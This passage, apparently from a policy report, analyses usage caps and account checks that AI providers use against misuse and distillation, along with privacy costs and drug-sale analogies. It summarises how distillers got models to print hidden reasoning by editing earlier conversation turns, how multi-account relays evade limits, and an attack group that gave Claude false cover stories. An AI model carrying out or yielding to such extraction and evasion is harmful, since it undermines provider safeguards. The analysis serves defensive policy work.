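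Sellers then found cheaper phone numbers. Many used free internet calling services, and some used short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. The researchers suspected that these short-lived numbers came from people paid to pass the checks. Prices for verified Google accounts fell by 30 to 40% until Google penalised the phone carriers that abusers used most. The check did raise prices, but Google had to keep adjusting it.

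A price of less than a cent would still be under a dollar after a hundredfold increase. That would deter the bulk scammer in the earlier example only if each account allowed fewer than about 100 messages.

### Payment cards and identity documents

A payment check shows the provider a card number and billing name, so the provider can refuse a card that another account already uses. Someone evading the limit then needs a different card, perhaps a stolen one, for each account. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, some resellers instead exploit education and corporate discounts, or split one subscription among several users. Payment checks don't catch split subscriptions, because the users share one account that is paid for with a genuine card.

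Identity documents are harder to get in bulk. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring some API customers to verify their organisation with a government-issued ID before they could use its most advanced models. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Someone who wanted to verify 20 organisations would need IDs from 20 people, or more than four and a half years with a single ID.

People can get around this check with forged or stolen documents, or by paying to use someone else's. A relay service can also have a real person pass the check and then resell that person's access to anyone.

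### Counting linked accounts together

If several accounts seem to have the same owner, the provider can make them share one allowance. In the earlier example, 20 accounts with 50 tries each gave an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. If the provider links those accounts into four groups that each share 50 tries, the attacker gets 200 tries and an 18% chance.

The provider has to infer the groups from things that accounts have in common, many of which honest accounts also share:

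| Shared feature | How an evader can avoid it | Honest accounts that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Use a different card for each account | Families, or staff with a company card |
| Internet address | Rent access to home connections | Students, office workers and mobile users |
| Timing and wording of requests | Add random delays, vary the wording, mix in other customers' requests | Customers who run the same program |
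| Heavy use from the first day | Increase use gradually | A company that has switched from another provider |

Links between accounts can also form chains. If one student shares a payment card with a parent and an internet address with a whole university, a poorly designed system could put thousands of strangers in one group. Requiring two or three matching features before linking accounts would prevent most such mistakes, but it would also miss more of the people who take care to evade the limit.

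Monitoring can push evaders to keep each account's usage below the official cap. Suppose the provider investigates groups of accounts that regularly use more than a fifth of their allowance. The relay described earlier, which sold 10,000 queries a day through 200 accounts, would then need 1,000 accounts to avoid investigation. Honest customers can still use their full allowance, although some will be investigated. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) points out that heavy business use produces some of the same signals as distillation, so high volume alone doesn't prove distillation.

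Making linked accounts share one allowance is also gentler than banning them. If the provider links a customer to strangers by mistake, the customer loses some use but keeps the account. Someone who pays for extra accounts to evade the limit gets no extra use from them. Bans are still common. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 for all kinds of violations.

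### Anthropic's defences against distillation

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced "early evidence" that new methods had cut the data harvested through illicit distillation by around 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, specifies that this figure measures only the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

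Reasoning tokens are the text a model writes while working through a problem before it answers, and they are valuable for training another model. Claude's API returns this text in encrypted blocks, which the customer's software can't read but sends back with each new message so that Claude has the full context. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that someone who edited the part of the conversation preceding a block could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it.

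The API now returns an error if anyone has changed the earlier conversation. On some models this check applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation among new accounts. That gives distillers a reason to buy old accounts. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic removed that reason by applying the check to every API account.

On four recent models, a block also works only for the account that created it or one linked to it. If Anthropic bans a distiller's account, the distiller can't keep using its blocks from an unlinked account. Anthropic automatically links accounts within the same parent organisation, including organisations on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A distiller's accounts within one organisation can therefore share reasoning, but they are also easier to identify and ban together.

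A Chinese-language article by Xu (2026) on Wallstreetcn describes a further layer, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language. Its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that means fewer than one harmless request in 1,000, a company that sends 100,000 harmless requests a day could still have up to 100 of them blocked.

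The other layer discourages repeated attempts. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that a safeguard blocks if that safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If each attempt costs two cents and the classifier blocks 95% of attempts, each success costs 40 cents on average, because the distiller also pays for 19 failures. Collecting 16 million answers, about as many as in the February 2026 report, would then cost $6.4 million instead of $320,000.

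Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after the attacks began. The rate limit determines how much output a distiller can collect before a ban. An account on the Start tier can produce up to 12 million tokens of output in two hours, and an account with a tenth of that limit can produce 1.2 million. Low limits for new accounts and quick bans therefore reinforce each other.

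Xu gives only one combined result for all these measures, so the effect of the account checks alone is unknown. The classifier and the limits on access to reasoning probably accounted for most of the result, since they act directly on what Anthropic measured. In earlier campaigns, distillers had quickly replaced banned accounts. The stricter limits and the charges for blocked requests are the closest measures here to a usage cap aimed at misuse, but they depend on a classifier to select the accounts.

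The figures come from Anthropic, which can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers switched to a method it doesn't recognise, the measured total would fall even though they were still collecting data. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes the same kind of attack, in which operators manipulated the company's models into reproducing protected reasoning. The campaign dated back to at least the first week of July.

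A 99% fall in extracted reasoning also doesn't make distillation 99% less useful. Xu reports an Anthropic test in which a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill. A model trained on summaries of that reasoning solved 71.8%, which is 8.6 percentage points lower. Xu doesn't give the score without any distillation, so it's unclear how much the summaries helped.

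Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who would have paid for trillions of tokens. A provider that needs the money more might be reluctant to do the same.

### What the US agencies recommend

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that American AI companies improve detection, change their responses to suspected distillers, and share intelligence. For detection, they suggested monitoring how much of a subscription each customer uses, whether new accounts immediately use the maximum, and whether an account handles as much traffic as a large business. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the agencies want companies to compare timing and behaviour across pools of accounts. Rate limits also appear as one of several standard defences.

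The more contentious recommendation is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. A model could reason less deeply, take a different but correct route to the answer, or vary its style. The last two changes should keep answers useful to readers but make them less consistent as training data. The agencies favour secrecy because a distiller who knew about the change could switch to another account or provider, but they say companies should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators.

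Secrecy may not last, because the agencies also found that the Chinese companies test the quality of the answers they collect. Those that buy answers through relay services already have reason to test them. In a study by the German research centre CISPA, a relay's supposed Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. A distiller who sees a low score can't immediately tell whether the relay or the AI company caused it, but can drop that source either way.

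Honest customers could get worse answers too, and they wouldn't know to appeal. SecureWorld notes that now the policy is public, any heavy user might wonder whether it applies to them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* makes a similar complaint about hidden restrictions on AI research, arguing that Anthropic's filters have often flagged harmless requests. According to the same post, Anthropic did tell users when it switched them to another model over suspected distillation. Telling ordinary customers seems the better default, even if it helps some distillers, because people need to know when the answers they rely on have become less reliable.

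China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory, calling distillation a widely used and neutral technique and the accusations groundless.

### Sharing between companies

Someone evading a limit by spreading requests over several providers may look harmless to each of them. Providers can compare the internet addresses, payment details and request patterns they associate with misuse, so that an evader caught by one has to change them at every provider.

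This already happens to some extent through published reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that Anthropic's report on an influence campaign let OpenAI link the campaign to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before. But publication is slow, and a relay can replace an account within hours.

Faster sharing would mean competitors exchanging information about customers, some of whom have done nothing wrong. SecureWorld observes that the agencies didn't say who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have. The White House's April 2026 memo on distillation had also promised to share information and help companies coordinate. Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese AI companies much.

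### Wider access for verified users

Providers can also make identity checks voluntary and reward the people who pass them. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 for people who defend computer systems. Individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for whole teams, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme. Members still had to follow OpenAI's rules, which forbid stealing data and testing systems without permission. Anthropic followed in April with its Cyber Verification Program, which covers work such as looking for software flaws and testing a client's defences.

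These programmes change what a model will help with, not how much a customer can use it. But they could make a limit on refused requests more practical, because a provider could set the limit higher for verified researchers and keep it low for everyone else.

Verification also makes it harder to lie about one's job. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign told Claude that its members worked for security firms, and Claude had no way to check. With a verification scheme, the group would have needed a convincing company and a person willing to put their name to it. A state can arrange both, but many criminals would find it difficult. But verified accounts are more attractive to steal, because the thief gets their wider access.

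### Would the law require identity checks?

Banks must identify their customers, and some US officials have wanted similar rules for computing. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train very powerful models. The proposal covered customers who rent computers to run their own software, so it would not apply to a person who only sends questions to somebody else's model, or to a company that distils a model through its API.

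Another approach is to penalise people who evade the limit. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, defines unauthorised access to include bypassing a provider's identity checks or using fraudulent credentials (CNAS, 2026). A law with that definition would give providers a stronger case against relay services, but it wouldn't oblige any provider to check identities. It would also be hard to enforce against people in China.

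### Privacy and exclusion

Requiring a phone number or passport links everything a person asks a chatbot to their real name. People ask about illnesses, debts and politics, so a leak or a government demand for the data could do serious harm. Companies also find other uses for the data. PogoWasRight's *How to protect your phone number on Twitter* criticises Twitter for locking accounts it took for bots until their owners supplied a phone number. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty after US regulators accused it of targeting adverts with phone numbers it had collected for security.

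Other people can't pass the checks, for example because they have no passport, share a phone, or live in a country whose documents the provider doesn't accept. DMA's *Mobile phone Verification* (2014) asks whether scoring people by their phone numbers amounts to "weblining", the online version of banks refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods. A rule against pay-as-you-go numbers would stop some fraudsters but also turn away people who can't get a contract.

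Providers can reduce both problems by checking only users whose accounts look suspicious or who ask for access to risky capabilities. They can also offer several ways to pass the check and delete documents afterwards. But a provider that deletes everything can't tell when the same passport is used again, so it has to keep at least a code derived from each document.

A proof of personhood would let a provider count people without learning who they are. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out a version called a personhood credential in 2024. One way to build it works like this:

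1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that a person doesn't already have a credential. It then certifies a secret number stored on the person's phone.
2. When the person signs up for an AI service, the phone combines the secret number with the name of the service to calculate a pseudonym.
3. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the pseudonym comes from a certified number, which doesn't reveal the number.
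4. The service counts all use under that pseudonym. If the same person opens a second account, the phone produces the same pseudonym again.

Each service gets a different pseudonym for the same person, so two companies can't match their records. This protects privacy, but it also means companies can't use the pseudonym to warn each other about an evader, who can get a fresh allowance from each one. A wrongful ban also becomes more serious, because the person can't just open another account.

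People could still sell or rent out their credentials, as some already sell their time to solve CAPTCHAs. But one worker can solve thousands of CAPTCHAs, whereas each person would have only one credential, so a relay with 20,000 accounts would need 20,000 people. At $20 each, they would cost $400,000, which a large AI company could afford but most fraudsters could not. The relay would need fewer people if each could get credentials from several issuers.

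Personhood credentials suit chat subscriptions better than the API. A company's software may send millions of requests on behalf of thousands of employees and customers, so one person's allowance would be far too small. If the limit applied to the company instead, the provider would have to decide whether the company is real, and it is much easier to found another company than to get a second personhood credential.

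## How much benefit remains after honest users' losses and switching to other models?

A cap can block a lot of misuse and still do more harm than good if most misusers carry on elsewhere, or if honest users lose valuable work. A simple formula sets out the balance:

net benefit = *H*(1 − *d*) − *L*

*H* is the harm misusers would have done with the requests the cap refuses. It excludes harm they can still do within their allowance or through extra accounts. Displacement, *d*, is the share of blocked activity that moves to another tool, place or method. *L* is the loss to honest users, including abandoned work, time spent waiting and money spent on substitutes.

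Displacement should be weighted by harm. A blocked hacker who moves to a weaker model and does half as much damage counts as half displaced. Honest users can switch too, and a programmer who finishes a job on a rival's model is set back only by the extra trouble and any difference in quality. If everyone can switch easily, a cap does little to burden honest users or prevent misuse.

### When nearly everyone who reaches the cap is honest

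Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 200 are misusers. In one month, its cap stops 10,000 honest users and 60 misusers. Misusers are then about 0.6% of the people stopped, and the cap stops about 167 honest users for each misuser.

The cap stops 30% of misusers and only 1% of honest users. But honest users outnumber misusers by about 5,000 to 1, so the cap stops about 170 honest users for every misuser it stops.

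If each honest user who reaches the cap loses $20 worth of use, *L* is $200,000 for the month. The table shows the average harm per misuser that the cap would have to block to offset this loss.

| Displacement | Harm blocked per misuser to break even |
|---|---|
| 0% | $3,333 |
| 50% | $6,667 |
| 90% | $33,333 |
| 99% | $333,333 |

A single serious case can determine whether a cap is worthwhile. If the cap interrupted one $500,000 extortion and 59 trivial offences, the average loss prevented per offence would be about $8,300, before accounting for displacement. The cap would then be worthwhile at 50% displacement but not at 90%.

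A cap disrupts honest users much less if exceeding it only triggers a closer look, because they can keep working while the provider checks. Suppose the check flags 90% of misusers and 1% of honest users. Among the 10,060 people over the cap, it would flag 54 misusers and 100 honest users, so misusers would make up 35% of flagged accounts. If the provider ran the same check on all million users, it would flag 180 misusers and about 10,000 honest users, so misusers would make up only 1.8%. At ten minutes per flagged account, staff would need 26 hours to review the accounts if the check covered only people over the cap, and about 1,700 hours if it covered everyone.

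The shorter list leaves out the 140 misusers who never reach the cap. The check may also be less accurate for heavy users, since a professional security tester's requests look much like an attacker's. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the honest users over the cap, only about one flagged account in ten would belong to a misuser. That is still accurate enough to select accounts for human review, but not to ban them automatically.

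### Comparing the value of use with the harm of misuse

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They suggest that decision-makers estimate two ratios and multiply them:

- The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of honest use.
- The targetedness ratio compares how strongly a measure affects misuse and honest use. It is the chance of catching a misuse divided by the chance of wrongly catching an honest use, multiplied by the effect on the misuses caught divided by the effect on the honest uses caught.

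(At one point their text defines the targetedness ratio the other way up, but their equation uses this version, which is the one that makes sense.)

The product is the harm prevented divided by the honest value lost, so a measure does more good than harm if it is above 1. The framework has no term for displacement, but multiplying by (1 − *d*) adds one. In the invented example, the cap is 30 times as likely to catch a misuser as an honest user. If it cuts the activity of the users it catches by the same proportion in both groups, the targetedness ratio is 30. Without displacement, the cap is worthwhile if total misuse does more than a thirtieth as much harm as honest use does good. With 90% displacement, the harm has to be more than a third as large as the good, which seems unlikely for an ordinary AI service.

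Anderljung and Hazell say that restrictions on what people can do with AI are often a blunt tool, because they apply long before any harm occurs, when little is known about the user's purpose. They think such restrictions are more likely to be justified if later defences are inadequate, the potential harm is great, and the restriction can be aimed narrowly at misuse. A cap on total use is poorly targeted at misuse. They also suggest reducing access for users who repeatedly produce content that looks inappropriate, which is closer to a cap that triggers a review.

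They also argue that a restriction can be worthwhile even if some people get around it. In their example, restricting a model that designs toxic molecules would leave fewer people able to cause harm, even though someone determined could train their own.

### Who loses most

Caps most affect the heaviest users and new customers who haven't yet earned a higher limit. Both groups include people whose work makes AI or computer systems safer.

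Researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour may need thousands of queries, many of them deliberately harmful. Anderljung and Hazell warn that reducing academics' access could make it harder for society to scrutinise powerful models. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued that AI companies' terms of service, and the risk of losing an account, discourage independent safety research. Hundreds of people signed an open letter asking companies to protect this research. These complaints are mainly about bans, but a limit on refused requests would affect the same researchers.

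Security defenders can be even heavier users, because an attacker may need only one flaw while a defender wants to find and fix all of them, as in OpenAI's $1.2 million run on Linux. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. His warning wasn't about caps, but a strict cap would make the imbalance worse.

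Standard limits leave small firms less room to grow. A three-person company with a sudden rush of orders may get the same allowance as a new fraudster, because the provider has no history for either. Verified-access programmes could help if they came with higher limits, although a small firm may not have time to apply.

### How far behind are the alternatives?

A blocked user can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. No provider can cap its use, so how much switching occurs depends partly on how good these models are.

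In October 2026, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was about as capable as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

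The gap in general ability is smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model's score on a broad index and checked when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grew daily because no better open-weight model appeared. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

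Other estimates of the lag vary. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months for two earlier open-weight models, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, estimates four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, intentionally or not, so the private-test estimate may be closer to the lag a user would experience.

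The lag also overstates the protection, because many attackers don't need the best model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users to build working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the safeguards on the previous version, GLM-5.2, allow it to help develop such attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in another evaluation. Someone who switches to such a model to avoid a cap may therefore avoid refusals too.

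Attackers are already using these alternatives. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said attacks had become cheaper largely because of widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software had not exploited any new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

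The NCSC's report shows that substitute models are good enough for ordinary attacks, but it doesn't measure displacement. Some of these attackers may have switched after hitting a cap or a ban elsewhere, while others may have chosen a cheap model from the start. Only those who switched count towards *d* in the formula. The others reduce *H*, because a cap on a closed model never affected them.

### Why a cap matters most for the newest abilities

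In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had made it pointless to argue about restricting the most powerful closed ones. This is convincing for abilities that open-weight models already have. Any current model can write a fake news article, so a propagandist who reaches a cap can switch to another model and lose almost nothing. For that kind of misuse, *d* is probably close to 1.

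The argument that attackers can switch models is less convincing for the newest abilities, because a model six months behind can always fail at a task that the newest model always completes. GPT-6 Astra could break into AISI's hardened test network, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GLM-5.3 scores slightly below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index, so it would probably fail too. So an attacker who reaches the cap on GPT-6 Astra probably couldn't break into such a network by switching to an open-weight model.

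The attacker could still use a relay service or a rival company's closed model. If only one company had a particular ability, its cap would affect everyone who wanted that ability. Once two or three companies have it, each company's cap protects much less unless the others set similar caps.

A cap also protects less once open-weight models catch up, because attackers can switch to them. If a cap on a new ability prevents $1 million of harm a month and open-weight models catch up after six months, the cap prevents at most $6 million before switching rises sharply, or $3 million if they catch up after three. It could prevent more if defenders use those months to fix the flaws the new model can find. They need heavy access to the same model to do that, so a cap that applies equally to everyone slows repairs as well as attacks.

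Caps could also lengthen the time other developers take to catch up. Illicit distillation may help them do so faster, and some of the companies accused of it release open-weight models. If limits on bulk collection slow these companies down, switching to other models would stay low for longer. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months that would add.

### Do people switch when something gets in their way?

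People may not use a substitute even when one exists. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that much of China's internet censorship works like a tax, by making information slower or more troublesome to find. For example, people can reach many blocked foreign websites through a VPN, software that routes their traffic through another country, but most don't bother. In her survey of city residents, the minority who used VPNs tended to be younger and better educated. Small obstacles stopped most people, but not those who really wanted the information.

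Many people also had little interest in what the censors were hiding. Yuyu Chen and David Yang, in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting past the censorship, but free access alone had little effect on how much politically sensitive news the students read. By contrast, a misuser who reaches a cap has already shown that they want what the model produces. The majority Roberts describes is a better guide to casual users, while her determined minority is a better guide to professional criminals.

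Sudden restrictions can backfire. When China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, many users who had shown little interest in politics got VPNs to keep sharing photographs. William Hobbs and Roberts found that these users then joined other blocked services, such as Twitter, and began reading about forbidden political topics. An AI company that abruptly lowers its caps could similarly lead ordinary customers to learn to use relay services or open-weight models, which would also put them outside the company's other safeguards.

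### Limits on buying paracetamol

Britain has limited sales of the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen) since September 1998 to reduce overdose deaths. Ordinary shops can sell packs of up to 16 tablets, and pharmacies can sell packs of up to 32. Like a forwarding limit on WhatsApp, the rule applies to each pack or purchase rather than each person, so someone can buy more at another shop.

*UK legislation on analgesic packs*, a before-and-after study from 2004, reports that large paracetamol overdoses fell by 20% in the second and third years after the legislation. Admissions to specialist liver units and liver transplants for paracetamol poisoning fell by around 30% over four years. Ibuprofen overdoses increased, but with little or no effect on deaths. Some people may therefore have switched to a less dangerous drug, in which case only a little of the harm was displaced. A later study estimated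 that deaths up to 2009 were 43% lower than earlier trends predicted. Deaths still averaged 121 a year, according to Medical Xpress (2013).

Critics doubt that the law caused the fall. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, found that the death rate dropped by 2.69 per million people after the law came in, but deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants fell similarly. Antidepressants are a better comparison than aspirin, which the same law restricted, because they were available only on prescription throughout. The fall in antidepressant deaths suggests that fatal paracetamol poisonings might have declined without the law. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* adds that the benefits seen in England and Wales did not appear in Scotland.

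Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, responded that Morgan's conclusion might well puzzle readers, given that average deaths had fallen from 212 a year to 154. This 27% drop is consistent with a real effect of the law, but it can't show what would have happened without the law, which is the point in dispute.

*Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* (Brand, Bale and colleagues, 2024) looked at 127 people who came to one hospital after an overdose. In 77% of cases they had taken tablets that were already at home, and in the researchers' earlier interviews most people had acted with very little planning. Smaller packs can help these people by leaving fewer tablets in the house. Those who had bought tablets for the purpose took about twice as many on average and showed a stronger wish to die. The limit on pack size hadn't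 stopped them from buying a large amount, though it may have stopped others who never came to the hospital.

This suggests that caps and friction would modestly reduce impulsive misuse of AI. It provides little evidence about professional misuse, because a criminal who plans to make money has more reason to switch to another model.

### Limits on buying pseudoephedrine

The US limit on pseudoephedrine is a closer parallel to professional misuse. Illegal laboratories can turn this decongestant into methamphetamine. Since 2006, federal law has limited customers to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days over the counter. Customers must show identification, and the shop records the sale. Many states had introduced their own restrictions shortly before the federal law took effect.

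The number of methamphetamine labs and related sites that police found fell from about 24,000 in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, then rose to about 15,000 by 2010, according to a 2013 US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report on state and local controls. The GAO attributed the rebound to producers adopting a method that needed less pseudoephedrine at a time and recruiting groups of people to buy the legal maximum from one shop after another. This second tactic, known as smurfing, is similar to using multiple accounts to get around an AI usage cap. Electronic systems that tracked each buyer's total across shops didn't solve the problem, because producers could recruit more buyers or use false identification.

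The limits also affected production more than drug use. Carlos Dobkin, Nancy Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg (2014) compared states that restricted sales at different times. They estimated that the restrictions cut the number of labs by 36%, but found no clear fall in methamphetamine consumption. Large producers, mostly in Mexico, could supply the same customers. Displacement was therefore high for harm from using the drug, but lower for fires and toxic waste in American homes, because production that moved abroad no longer caused them there.

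Oregon went further in 2006 and required a prescription for pseudoephedrine. The GAO reported that meth lab incidents in the state fell by more than 90% from their peak. Critics replied that incidents had fallen similarly in several nearby states without a prescription rule. Morgan and colleagues had made the same kind of comparison between paracetamol and other drugs.

These limits hurt honest customers. Many manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine in the cold remedies on open shelves, so people could still buy something without asking a pharmacist. Millions of people with colds switched to phenylephrine, but in 2023 a panel of advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded unanimously that it doesn't relieve a blocked nose when taken by mouth at the usual dose. Methamphetamine users, meanwhile, had found an effective substitute.
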